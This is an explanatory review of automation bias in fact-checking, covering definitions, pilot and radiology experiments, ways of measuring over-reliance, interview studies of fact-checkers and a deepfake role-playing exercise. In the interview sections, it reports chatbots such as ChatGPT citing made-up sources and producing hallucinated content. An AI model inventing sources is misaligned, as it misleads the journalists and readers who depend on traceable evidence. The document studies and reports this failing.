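# Fact-checkers' reliance on automated tools and the risk of automation bias

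## What is automation bias, and where can it enter fact-checking?

Fact-checking means establishing whether a public statement is true and publishing the answer with the evidence. It began in journalism, where some American news magazines have employed people since the 1920s to verify their own articles before printing them. Most organisations that call themselves fact-checkers today instead examine what politicians, campaigners and social media users have already told the public. They include units of large news agencies, such as Agence France-Presse, and small independent organisations, such as Full Fact in Britain. *Autonomation, not Automation* (Hrckova, Moro and colleagues, 2022) cites a census of 378 active fact-checking projects worldwide, and some countries have only one fact-checker. A workforce of that size cannot read every dubious claim in circulation, so fact-checkers have turned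 to software.

Automated tools are useful to fact-checkers but make mistakes. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves and to discount or not seek information that contradicts it. Fact-checkers guard against faulty tools by looking at the evidence themselves, and automation bias makes them less likely to do so. Readers then get a verdict that carries the authority of a human check, although the fact-checker did less checking than they suppose.

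### One claim on its way through the desk

Researchers divide the work of fact-checking in different ways. *True or False* (Micallef, Armacost and colleagues, 2022) starts from five stages identified by the journalism scholar Lucas Graves: choosing a claim, contacting whoever made it, tracing how it developed, working with experts, and explaining the conclusion. Computer scientists tend to use a simpler scheme. *Report on the user needs of fact-checkers* (Dierickx, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2022) quotes one with four steps: extracting the statement, turning it into questions, getting answers from relevant sources, and reaching a verdict. The second list leaves out contacting people, which is the part of the job that software helps with least.

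In a hypothetical case, a member of parliament posts a video of a packed emergency ward with the caption "Hospital waiting times have doubled since 2022."

**Monitoring.** A fact-checker first has to come across the post. When Hrckova and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers in Slovakia, Czechia and Poland in the winter of 2021–22, one described going through lists of notorious pages every morning, some with about 800 pages, in CrowdTangle, a dashboard for tracking public posts that Meta shut down in August 2024. Others had set up fake profiles that followed suspicious accounts so that the platform would recommend similar content. A claim detector has a narrower job. It picks out statements that may be worth checking from speech or text, reducing a day of posts and debate transcripts to a short list. The fact-checker still decides which sources to watch, which alerts to open, and whether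 to look at anything that triggered no alert. That last decision is easy to overlook because nothing prompts it.

Automation bias can enter when a desk selects which claims to check from a queue too long to check in full. Tools supply counts of shares and views, or a score for how checkable a sentence is. None of the organisations in the Central European interviews had general guidelines for choosing, and most judged a claim's effect on society by intuition. Suppose the hospital post has few shares but its author is about to become health minister. An editor has to see that the appointment matters more than the share count. Without written criteria, the editor may well choose by the number on the dashboard instead.

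**Search for earlier checks.** Politicians repeat themselves and rumours cross borders, so the checker next uses a claim matcher to look for earlier fact-checks of the same or a similar claim. In the hospital case, it might return a colleague's article on waiting times between 2018 and 2022. The checker has to decide whether that article covers the same claim, and here it does not. She may be inclined to accept the bad match anyway because a fact-checker wrote the article. The Central European fact-checkers rarely used secondary sources such as newspapers as evidence, but they made one large exception for checks published by other fact-checking organisations, which they considered the most credible secondary source.

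**Evidence gathering.** The checker now needs the health ministry's figures, a statistician who can explain a break in the series, and a reply from the politician's office. A search assistant, often a chatbot, retrieves sources and summarises them in answer to a question. For the video, she can use the InVID-WeVerify browser plug-in, which cuts footage into still frames and lets her run a reverse image search on each. She can also use a media detector, which estimates whether an image, video or recording was generated or altered. She decides what "waiting time" means, which source to believe and when to stop looking. The detector may correctly find no trace of manipulation in footage filmed in another country in 2020, but she would be wrong to conclude from that result that the video supports the caption.

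**Verdict.** Some systems propose a verdict, the conclusion about a claim, and much research aims to produce one. If the average wait rose by 60% and doubled in one specialty, someone still has to decide whether the claim is false, misleading or half true. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) read the introductions of 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and found that 22% aimed to automate the process completely, while 18% aimed to assist people who write fact-checks. Of the papers that aimed to replace professionals, 81% relied on sorting claims into categories and only 31% included any retrieval of evidence. Yet Schlichtkrull and colleagues point out that good fact-checks consist mainly of finding and explaining evidence, and that the label is a minor part. The fact-checkers in the Central European interviews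 called the judgement itself intuitive and said it comes with long practice.

**Editing.** In the same interviews, every organisation had at least one editor review a check before publishing it. The editor decides whether the evidence supports the verdict, but by then the tools' suggestions look like any other sentences and links in the draft. Unless the checker marks them, her editor cannot tell which sources she found by telephone and which she first saw in a chatbot's summary, or which sources the summary left out.

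The list of tools in these interviews is dated, but the stages of the work have probably changed much less. Micallef and colleagues interviewed 21 fact-checkers from 19 countries and found their work spread across separate, unconnected tools. Dierickx and colleagues had earlier counted 133 tools available to fact-checkers, but did not establish how many were used daily. When work is spread out this way, no single system can record which suggestions a fact-checker saw, accepted or rejected, which limits what anyone can know about the work.

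### The terms, with the hospital claim as the example

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues coined the phrase "automation bias". They defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software). A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so by this definition the fault lies in the searching and thinking that a person skips. The definition also includes two kinds of mistake that result.

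A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong output. The claim matcher links the hospital post to the older article, the checker copies that article's verdict, and the desk publishes "false" about a period nobody had examined. An omission error is missing something because the tool did not flag it. The claim detector skips the politician's sentence, perhaps because she phrased it as a question, and the desk never considers it. Unlike commission errors, which leave a published text that somebody can correct, omission errors leave no record, so nobody can count them from a fact-checking organisation's archive.

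Over-reliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The checker over-relies if she accepts a media detector's "authentic" label on a fabricated recording of the politician. She under-relies if the detector correctly marks the recording as generated but she dismisses the warning because the voice sounds natural. An override is her decision, good or bad, to set a suggestion aside and use her own judgement. Over-reliance overlaps with commission error but is not identical to it, since a checker who accepts a wrong match has over-relied even if her editor catches it before publication. Ideally, she would show appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference.

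*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people act on a system's cue, or on the absence of one, without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available, from a strong form, in which they do so despite being aware of that evidence. The checker who never opens the ministry's spreadsheet shows the weak form. If she opens it, sees that it contradicts the chatbot's summary and uses the summary anyway, she shows the strong form. Showing her the evidence might correct the weak form, but in the strong form she has already seen it.

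Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, object to the terms "over-reliance" and "complacency" because these words imply that the operator got lazy and needs training. They describe other routes to the same mistake. A tool with many false alarms uses up the time its user needed for looking around, or a user who would normally act on a borderline sign waits to see whether the tool flags it too. Both could happen on a fact-checking desk. For example, a detector that flags 200 sentences a day can take up the hour in which an editor used to read the transcript, and she may then miss a claim without having trusted the detector at all. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to use "over-reliance" only as a count of wrong outputs accepted and to leave open why a person accepted them.

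### From cockpits to clinics

The idea comes from aviation. Mosier and her colleagues found both kinds of error among pilots in simulated flights, but did not compare people who had an automated aid with people who didn't. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) then made that comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, *Automation*, describes what is evidently the same experiment in more detail.

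Eighty undergraduates completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the monitor could be wrong but the gauges and map were always correct. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

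Participants with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to flag, while participants without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%) of the same six. Participants with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though a gauge on the same screen contradicted them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Over all 100 events, however, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without automation outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events where the monitor failed, not of the whole task. A good tool can raise the total score and still cause mistakes that its user would hardly ever have made alone.

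Automated aids have had similarly mixed effects in medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed the literature with a focus on healthcare. They noted that most studies find better overall performance with clinical decision aids, but that this research often overlooks the new errors the aids can introduce. Alberdi and colleagues had studied one such aid, a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Earlier evaluations had concluded that on average it helped or made no difference. Their own analysis found that it reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for other readers on other cases, effects that can cancel out in an average.

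Expertise only partly protects people from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on both problems, concluded that novices and experts alike monitor automation poorly when juggling several tasks, and that simple practice does not fix this. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies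 on the subject, in fields such as healthcare, law and public administration.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to fact-checking. Skitka's students had seconds to respond, while a fact-checker may have a day, plus an editor. The extra time should make checking more likely. But the students could refute the monitor by glancing at a gauge that was always right. To refute a chatbot's summary, a fact-checker may have to find a table in a ministry's archive and then work out whether the ministry changed its definitions. The extra work should make checking less likely. Aviation data cannot show which effect is stronger on a news desk.

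### Confirmation bias, justified trust and aversion

Confirmation bias is the habit of giving too much weight to evidence for what one already believes and ignoring evidence against it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* distinguishes a clinician who protects her own presumed diagnosis in this way from one who shows automation bias by accepting the system's guidance and no longer looking for confirmation. A fact-checker who thinks a politician is a liar, gets "false" from a tool and publishes "false" may be showing either bias. An experimenter can separate them by changing only the tool's output. If the checker now publishes "true", she was following the tool. If she still publishes "false" and finds a reason to distrust the tool, she was following her prior belief. The two biases can also work together, when people accept a suggestion because it agrees with them but would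 otherwise have examined it closely. Detecting this requires an experiment that varies both the tool's output and the checker's prior opinion.

Justified trust is harder to separate from automation bias, because nobody can verify everything. A person who accepts the output of a tool that is right 99 times in 100 will sometimes accept an error, but relying on the tool is reasonable if the stakes are low and checking takes an hour. Automation bias means giving an output more weight than its record and the other available evidence warrant, so an accepted error does not by itself prove bias. Skitka's experiment is persuasive because it rules out most justifications for relying on the monitor: participants knew that the gauges were perfect and the monitor was not, and they could see the gauges. Some researchers consider even this kind of reliance sensible. Alberdi and colleagues cite the argument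 that operators under heavy workload knowingly rely on an imperfect aid to save attention for other tasks. In fact-checking, this argument has some force at the monitoring stage, where people without a claim detector may be able to read almost nothing. It has very little force at the verdict stage, because a fact-checking organisation exists to do the verification that others skip.

Aversion to algorithms is the opposite fault, a reluctance to use a tool's output because it is automated, even when the tool has a better record than the user. It leads to under-reliance, but not every rejection of a correct output is aversion. One Polish fact-checker told Hrckova and colleagues that journalists can face a lawsuit over anything they write, and fact-checking sites generally show readers the sources behind a judgement. If a tool correctly labels a claim "false" but gives no source, fact-checkers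 have nothing from it to publish. Rejecting that output is an ordinary editorial decision, but a researcher who only counts rejected correct suggestions will record it as under-reliance. One person can also have both faults, resenting a program that proposes verdicts while never wondering what the claim detector failed to show her.

### A hundred suggestions

Suppose a tool gives a fact-checker 100 suggested verdicts, each "true" or "false", and 80 are right and 20 are wrong. She accepts 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones.

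Her agreement rate is (76 + 12) / 100, or 88%. Her under-reliance is the share of right suggestions she rejected, 4 / 80, or 5%. Her over-reliance is the share of wrong suggestions she accepted, 12 / 20, or 60%. She accepted most of the tool's wrong suggestions, which the high agreement rate alone would not reveal.

The agreement rate cannot show this, because very different checkers can have the same rate. In the table below, the first row shows the checker just described, and the other two show colleagues with the same tool and the same 100 claims.

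| Checker | Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | Agreement | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76 | 12 | 88% | 5% | 60% |
| Second | 80 | 8 | 88% | 0% | 40% |
| Third | 68 | 20 | 88% | 15% | 100% |

The second checker tells good suggestions from bad ones fairly well. The third has it backwards, and accepts every wrong suggestion while rejecting 12 right ones. A manager who looked only at how often staff accept the tool's output would find no difference between them. This is why, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, researchers often measure reliance separately on good and bad outputs. (Other studies ask whether person and tool together are more accurate than the person alone, which is a different question.)

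Even the 60% does not yet show how many of her errors the tool caused, because some claims are hard and she might have got them wrong without it. Comparable fact-checkers could check the same 20 claims without the tool. If they err on 6, the tool accounts for 12 − 6 = 6 of her 12 errors, and the difficulty of the claims accounts for the other 6.

The comparison has to use the same claims, because the claims a tool gets wrong are likely to be harder than average for people too. Software and people often stumble over the same things, such as a misleading statistic or a missing date. Suppose fact-checkers without a tool err on 5% of claims in general. That rate predicts one error in 20 claims, so if fact-checkers made 12 errors with the tool, one would blame it for 11, even though they might have made some of those errors without it. Dratsch's study of radiologists has a similar limitation.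 The dramatic fall in accuracy was between mammograms with right suggestions and mammograms with wrong ones, and right suggestions presumably helped some readers, which widened the gap. The gap therefore reflects how strongly the suggestions influenced readers, and can't show how many errors the same readers would have made without suggestions.

An unaided baseline mattered less in the cockpit task. Someone without an automated monitor has little reason to press the button for a gauge in its normal range, so Skitka had no unaided comparison for commission errors, which she considered possible only with an aid. Fact-checkers often reach wrong verdicts unaided, so studies of them need that baseline. They also need far more than one person and 20 claims, since chance alone could easily produce a gap between 6 errors and 12.

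A second way to get a baseline is to ask the same person twice, before and after she sees the suggestion. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance using the person's own prior prediction, because without it a researcher cannot tell whether she followed the advice or already agreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the first answer already matches the advice, a researcher cannot infer anything about reliance from the final one. If the checker's first answers to the 20 items with wrong suggestions are right on 14 and wrong on 6, only the 14 are informative. If she then abandons 6 of those 14 correct answers, her over-reliance on this stricter count is 6 / 14, or 43%, where the simpler count gave 60%. Two studies could report these different figures for identical behaviour, and a reader who compared them would wrongly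 conclude that one group was more gullible.

Asking fact-checkers for a verdict both before and after they see a tool's suggestion has a serious weakness as a way to study automation bias. They must look for evidence to give the first verdict, and automation bias is supposed to cause people not to look. The design can therefore detect when someone abandons a good answer for a bad suggestion, but not when someone would never have formed an answer without being asked for one. Detecting that requires separate groups with and without the tool, and preferably a record of which pages each person opened, because a wrong verdict alone does not show whether the person ignored contrary evidence or never looked for it.

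By the same arithmetic, agreement rates from a newsroom's logs don't measure reliance on a tool. A fact-checker who never sees the tool's output might correctly judge 70 of the 80 claims the tool gets right and misjudge 6 of the 20 it gets wrong. If only two verdicts are possible, the log would show 76% agreement even though she didn't rely on the tool at all.

Trust questionnaires also fail because people can underrate a tool and still follow it when it is wrong. Skitka's participants, asked afterwards how reliable the monitor had been, put the accuracy of its instructions at about 82% on average, when the true figure was 94%. Yet they had obeyed about two thirds of its wrong instructions. Alberdi and colleagues likewise found that automation bias could affect mammogram readers even when they said they mistrusted the program. Attitudes are still relevant. In Skitka's data, participants who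 believed that the monitor made them more accurate tended to commit more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.59 for commission. But only 39 people were surveyed, after the flights were over, and a correlation compares people with one another without establishing that any of them gave the monitor too much weight.

This matters for interviews, which supply much of what is known about working fact-checkers. A fact-checker who tells a researcher that she always verifies what a tool gives her may be sincere, as the students who rated the monitor at 82% presumably were, but her account may not match what she does.

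## When do fact-checkers say they accept or reject a tool's suggestion?

Fact-checkers mostly say they reject a suggestion when they cannot trace where it came from, and accept one when they can check it quickly or when little depends on it. Four research teams heard versions of this between 2022 and 2025, although some of what fact-checkers told them does not fit the pattern.

Between October 2023 and January 2024, about a year after the release of ChatGPT, Wolfe and Mitra (2024) interviewed 38 employees of 29 organisations about their use of generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) for *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking*. For *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating*, Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén (2024) spoke to 17 professionals at the four Nordic fact-checking organisations, in one round before ChatGPT appeared and another after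 it. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) questioned ten fact-checkers from five continents in mid-2024 for *Show Me the Work*. Between May and September 2025, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations operating in 41 countries. They used these interviews in both *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* and a companion article, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026).

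### Why they set suggestions aside

Fact-checkers often object to missing or invented sources. One participant told Wolfe and Mitra that ChatGPT's output was "largely unusable" because it sounded very good but cited made-up sources. Chatbots have improved since 2023, but the people Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had also encountered fabricated sources and citations in their work.

An invented citation is easy to expose because the link leads nowhere or the report does not exist. An answer with no traceable source may well be true, but it takes longer to check because the fact-checker has to do the search that the tool was supposed to save. A real source that does not support the tool's summary is probably the most dangerous, since a quick look at the link will not reveal the mismatch. An American journalist and trainer told Warren and colleagues that she would click through to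 every source to make sure it matched the tool's summary.

A Ukrainian investigative journalist in the same study said that she and her colleagues tested ChatGPT by asking it many questions about Ukrainian public figures. They got wrong answers, and she concluded that its output always needs a second check. This small test was sensible, because people who already know a subject can spot errors that they would miss on an unfamiliar one. But she gave no count of right and wrong answers, so her account doesn't show how often ChatGPT was wrong.

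Even an accurate answer with a working link may not satisfy fact-checkers, who want the court document or the original dataset. Warren and colleagues point out that automated systems tend to retrieve news articles and Wikipedia pages instead. For many claims, no document containing the answer exists yet. Andrew Dudfield, the head of AI at Full Fact, reviewed his organisation's past fact-checks and found that the vast majority involved "brand new information", according to Poynter, an American journalism institute. His colleagues had to consult experts and compare sources to get it. Full Fact develops AI tools for fact-checkers, so Dudfield has little reason to exaggerate how often this work is needed.

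Fact-checkers also distrust answers that vary. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question, and participants in Bozkurt and colleagues' study reported the resulting uncertainty as a persistent problem. One participant in Wolfe and Mitra's study, who develops AI for fact-checking, called the models "incredibly sensitive" to the wording of a request. Another had adjusted the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, and could hardly see any effect. A third described combining several versions of a request and taking the majority answer, then wondering whether this was really how anyone should use such a system.

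The doubt was reasonable, because taking a majority helps if the mistakes differ from one attempt to the next, but a model that has learned a false date may repeat it every time. Varying answers also conflict with a rule that all ten of Warren's participants consider important: readers should be able to retrace a fact-check. One Polish fact-checker wants readers to be able to open every website and tool he used and see what convinced him, which they can't do if a chatbot gives them a different answer to his question.

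Language also affects how reliable fact-checkers find a tool. A Nigerian journalist told Warren and colleagues that most AI tools did not understand African accents, including his own. He was one of five participants who found tools less reliable for languages other than English or for non-Western accents in English. An Argentine fact-checker, however, praised a transcription tool built by Argentinians. A fact-checker who works in two languages may therefore be right to accept a tool's output in one and reject it in the other. A questionnaire about her general trust in AI would not capture this difference.

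### Scores that nobody can interpret

Media detectors usually return a percentage with their result. Several of Warren's participants did not know how the tools calculated these numbers or what to do with them, and one Polish director asked how 65 percent confidence differed from 74 percent.

Such a number would have a clear meaning if the detector were calibrated, so that about 74 in 100 of the files it scored at 74 turned out to be generated. A detector can produce precise-looking percentages without being calibrated, or be calibrated on the developer's test images but not on the compressed, cropped videos that reach a news desk. A fact-checker who doesn't know how the detector performs on files like hers cannot interpret the score or explain it to readers. Another Polish participant said that a bare figure of 70% would make him more sceptical, though he would welcome one that came with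 a reason, such as a cited scientist's history of retracted papers.

Yet some fact-checkers do rely on the scores. An Indian fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that he might be about half sure that something was AI-generated, and that a detector's confidence then made him more confident too. Few people in these interviews describe a tool changing what they believed, and his response may have been reasonable if the detector is usually right. A Polish fact-checker, by contrast, said she doubted a detector when its score did not match her feeling that something was off. If one person had both habits, a detector could strengthen her opinion but would hardly ever change it, which would be confirmation bias. The two accounts come from different people, so this is only a possibility that an experiment could test.

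Five of the ten participants dealt with unreliable results by cross-checking, for example by running the same image or video through several tools. How much this helps depends on whether the tools make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three detectors misses one fake in ten. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss only one fake in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they share a weakness, perhaps because they were trained on similar images, all three could still miss one in ten, and their agreement would give unwarranted reassurance. Fact-checkers who don't know how the detectors work can't tell whether their errors are related.

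### What makes a suggestion acceptable

The fact-checkers in Warren's study were most relaxed about claim detectors. Most had not thought much about how these tools worked and were glad that the tools saved them time. Warren and colleagues call claim detection a relatively low-stakes task, because fact-checkers can use several tools for it and do not mind much if one is inaccurate. That reasoning is fair for false alarms, which take a few seconds each, but less convincing for omission errors.

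The Nigerian journalist had noticed that Full Fact's claim detector flagged sentences with figures and sentences with words such as "highest" or "lowest". This would help him guess where the detector is likely to fail, but he inferred it from the claims that the detector had flagged. To learn what it misses, he would have to read a transcript himself and compare it with the flagged claims.

Fact-checkers also accept help with tasks that no verdict depends on. The Danish organisation in the study by Dierickx and colleagues does not allow generative AI for gathering evidence, but its staff use ChatGPT to translate longer emails and improve their wording. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants asks ChatGPT for story ideas but never uses it to write a fact-check. Another sometimes asks GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT, where a photograph was taken. The answer is sometimes correct and sometimes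 only a hint for the next search. A wrong guess does little harm if the fact-checker then compares the photograph with the suggested location.

How quickly a fact-checker can check a suggestion matters at least as much as how often suggestions are right. Suppose she takes T minutes to find an answer unaided and c minutes to check a suggested one, and a share p of the suggestions are right. When a suggestion is wrong, she has to search from scratch, so her average time with the tool is c + (1 − p)T. The tool therefore saves time only if c is less than p × T.

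If the search takes 60 minutes, checking takes 10 and nine suggestions in ten are right, she needs 10 + 6 = 16 minutes on average. If only half of the suggestions are right, she needs 40 minutes, which is still an improvement. But if the tool gives no sources and she has to repeat the whole search, checking takes as long as searching (c = T), and even a perfectly accurate tool saves no time. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants described almost exactly this situation, saying that the team would double-check everything ChatGPT produced anyway and could find the answer themselves just as quickly. A Norwegian fact-checker similarly told Dierickx and colleagues that going through possible hallucinations (content the software has made up) would create a lot of additional work.

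Fact-checkers also accept suggestions more readily from tools with a good reputation, which they often seem to judge by who made the tool. Dierickx and colleagues link the credibility of the InVID-WeVerify plug-in to Agence France-Presse's role in developing it. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants recalled a fact-checker who hesitated to use Google's tools but would have trusted them easily if the New York Times had built them. That hesitation was partly a worry about data, and a maker's reputation is a sensible guide on that point. But reputation is a poor substitute for an error rate, because a respected organisation can build a detector that fails on Nigerian English.

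### What rejection costs

Two participants told Wolfe and Mitra that 90% accuracy is not good enough for fact-checkers. They are surely right about verdicts that go straight to publication, because ten false verdicts in every hundred would ruin an organisation. Another participant said that fact-checkers find it hard to "come back from a big mistake".

The 90% argument is a much weaker reason to reject a tool altogether. A fact-checker who catches eight of the ten wrong suggestions in every hundred publishes two errors, which should be compared with the number she would have published working alone. The participants did not give that number. In the example above, a tool that is right nine times in ten saves 44 minutes on each search. At five searches a day, a fact-checker who refuses it loses more than three and a half hours that she could have spent on claims nobody else will check. The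 organisations that Dierickx and colleagues studied in Finland and Sweden had three fact-checkers each.

Real tools may be much less than 90% accurate. Warren and colleagues cite an evaluation in which professional journalists judged that one automated system had classified only 59% of claims accurately, and that only 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. Fact-checkers would have good reason to ignore such a system's verdicts.

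Fact-checkers also reject tools for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that her organisation avoids paid media detectors because readers could not use them to repeat the check. If the paid detector is better, the organisation accepts a higher risk of error for the sake of transparency. It could run a paid detector alongside one that readers can use and publish the result they can reproduce, but it would then have to explain what to do when the results differ. Others object that companies trained their chatbots on journalists' work without paying for it. A Norwegian fact-checker told Dierickx and colleagues that he was mostly against automation because it takes away his job. Only his reason looks much like aversion to algorithms, and even he made an exception for repetitive tasks.

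Fact-checkers at desks with less money often have to do without a tool rather than choosing to reject it. The Nigerian journalist could not afford the premium features of some live claim detectors. If a transcription tool cannot transcribe his accent accurately, he has to type out the recording himself.

### Does the human always decide?

All 38 of Wolfe and Mitra's participants called human review of AI-generated content non-negotiable. Bozkurt and colleagues found that fact-checkers treat AI models as assistants in work led by people and set clear boundaries around automation. "Human judgment should guide the final decision," a fact-checker from South Asia told them, referring to AI-written notes on social media posts rather than his own fact-checking. The researchers report that others widely shared this view.

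Fact-checkers, rather than tools, probably approve the verdict in most published articles. At one Polish organisation, the whole team has to agree before an article appears. However, many decisions come before the verdict, and in several cases from the interviews, a tool had already made some of these.

One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants feeds ChatGPT the top 200 headlines from websites known for misinformation and receives an email every six hours with the main narratives and the names of the people and places involved. The participant chooses which narratives to pursue, but from a list that ChatGPT has already narrowed. Another participant adapted a model to write search queries, often in a language that the fact-checker does not speak. Writing them without the model would take hours, and the participant thought they might still miss some of the terms. But a fact-checker who can't read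 the language also can't tell whether the model has missed an important term. The Polish director whom Warren and colleagues interviewed uploads long documents to a customised version of ChatGPT and asks it questions. He can check any passage it points to, but he would have to read the document to find out what it left out.

Fact-checkers who use media detectors may be unable to form an independent opinion. The Indian participant said that generated images used to have extra fingers and waxy textures, but that newer versions of image generators had largely fixed this. A Polish fact-checker said that she does not always have the time and expertise to look closely enough, and that it was bizarre to have to trust tools she could not explain to readers. She still makes the final decision, but in effect she is deciding whether to believe the detector.

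Some systems send answers to the public without a person making the final decision. Bozkurt and colleagues found organisations that had developed chatbots to answer the public's questions about dubious claims, and Wolfe and Mitra had earlier heard about a test version of a GPT-4 chatbot that delivered information to users instantly. People may well have written the fact-checks behind the answers, but an instant reply leaves no time for anyone to check that the chatbot has matched the question to the right article or summarised it correctly.

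It would therefore be more accurate to say only that, in the work they describe, fact-checkers usually decide what to publish, using material that software has partly selected. They can't tell from having approved a verdict whether they would have reached a different one without the software.

### What an interview cannot reveal

The mistakes in these accounts are almost all ones that somebody caught, such as the invented sources or the wrong answers about Ukrainian politicians, because fact-checkers can't report mistakes they don't know about. The fact-checker in the earlier example accepted 12 of her tool's 20 wrong suggestions. If nobody has pointed out those 12 to her, she knows only about the eight she caught, and she would report that she had caught every wrong suggestion. A reader's complaint might reveal one or two of the others. Omission errors are even less likely to come up.

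Fact-checkers also cannot report their use of AI if they do not recognise it. Dierickx and colleagues found that many Nordic fact-checkers did not know whether the software they used contained AI. Someone who says she hardly relies on AI may be leaving out her search engine and translation program. Fact-checkers may also not know why they reached a verdict. Several in Warren's study struggled to describe their exact reasoning and spoke of instinct, although they pointed to evidence when the interviewer pressed them. The reasons fact-checkers give for overriding a tool could likewise be reconstructed afterwards.

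Professional norms give fact-checkers another reason to be careful about what they tell researchers. Their job is to check sources, so saying that they copied a chatbot's answer would mean admitting to a basic professional lapse. One of Wolfe and Mitra's participants thought that using generative AI too much might conflict with the code of principles that members of the International Fact-Checking Network commit to. The network, which sets standards for the field, also helped Wolfe and Mitra find some of their participants. In seven of their 30 interviews, several colleagues took part together, typically including a manager, and few employees would describe a shortcut in that setting. The Polish director told Warren and colleagues of "a sense of pride" in not using tools like ChatGPT, which could lead people to underreport their use.

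Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed only people who said they used generative AI in their work, at organisations that had signed the network's code. The sample therefore leaves out fact-checkers who reject generative AI completely, and organisations outside the network, which may supervise it less. The researchers found some of the organisations through records of grants, including grants for AI projects. Someone whose employer has received money to develop an AI tool has a reason to describe it as useful and carefully supervised.

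Fact-checkers' answers also depend on how researchers ask and how long the interviews last. Hrckova and colleagues asked Central European fact-checkers whether it would help to have an AI system prepare claims worth checking, which invites an opinion about a tool they may never have used. Warren and colleagues instead asked participants to talk through a claim they had recently worked on, which ties the answers to a real case. The second round of Nordic interviews, about generative AI, consisted of six conversations lasting four to twelve minutes each, so participants could state an attitude but had little time to reconstruct a decision.

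Watching people at work avoids some of these problems. *From Fact Checking to Content Moderation Inside a Newsroom* (2026) describes an ethnographic study of 35 fact-checkers and editors at a large European fact-checking organisation. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam began the study in 2022 and returned to the organisation's office three times over two years. The staff got to know them, and the researchers noticed that the fact-checkers were torn between loyalty to their contracts and colleagues and wanting to tell their story. People who feel that conflict with researchers they have known for two years are unlikely to be entirely frank in a single video call.

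For *Fact-Checking Automation*, Larraz, Salaverría and Serrano-Puche (2024) combined digital ethnography with interviews at Full Fact and the Duke Reporters' Lab, an American research centre, and found that the results of automation varied considerably between newsrooms. But when a fact-checker accepts a suggestion, neither the fact-checker nor an observer can tell whether it was a mistake unless somebody has independently established the right answer.

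## What do journalists do when a verification tool may be wrong?

Two research teams tested whether journalists accept wrong suggestions by giving them a tool that could be wrong and stories the researchers already knew to be true or false. In both experiments, journalists relied mainly on their own judgement, but the tool still swayed some of them when it should not have.

### Breaking news as a role-playing game

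For *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (2024), Saniat Sohrawardi and colleagues ran role-playing exercises with 24 American journalists. As in the game Dungeons & Dragons, one person described a situation, the players said what they wanted to do, and that person told them what happened next. The situation was a breaking news story with a video that might be a deepfake (footage generated or altered with AI). The journalists could investigate as they liked and could consult DeFake, a deepfake detector the researchers had built for them.

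DeFake looks for signs of manipulation within single frames, between consecutive frames, and in the sound. It also analyses the speaker's identity. This gives journalists more evidence than the bare percentage that puzzled the fact-checkers in Warren's interviews.

Scott Morgan, a radio reporter, was the first journalist to try the game, during the 2020 American presidential campaign. He described his session in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. He played a senior editor at a large news agency. A colleague showed him a tweet with a video in which Elon Musk announced that he was stepping down as head of Tesla and named his successor. Morgan asked whether the tweet came from Musk's real account, and Sohrawardi said it did. Morgan tried Tesla's front office and got no answer, then called an imaginary acquaintance at the company, who knew nothing. The supposed successor's account contained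 a single tweet.

Throughout, the screen showed three buttons: publish the story as real, publish it as fake, or publish nothing. Waiting also had a downside, because the tweet kept spreading. Morgan decided to say only that the story was unverified. Someone then tweeted from Musk's account that it had been hacked, and Tesla's shares fell by 5%. Morgan finally agreed to publish the hacking story without having spoken to anyone who could confirm it, and he was unhappy about guessing even though he was right.

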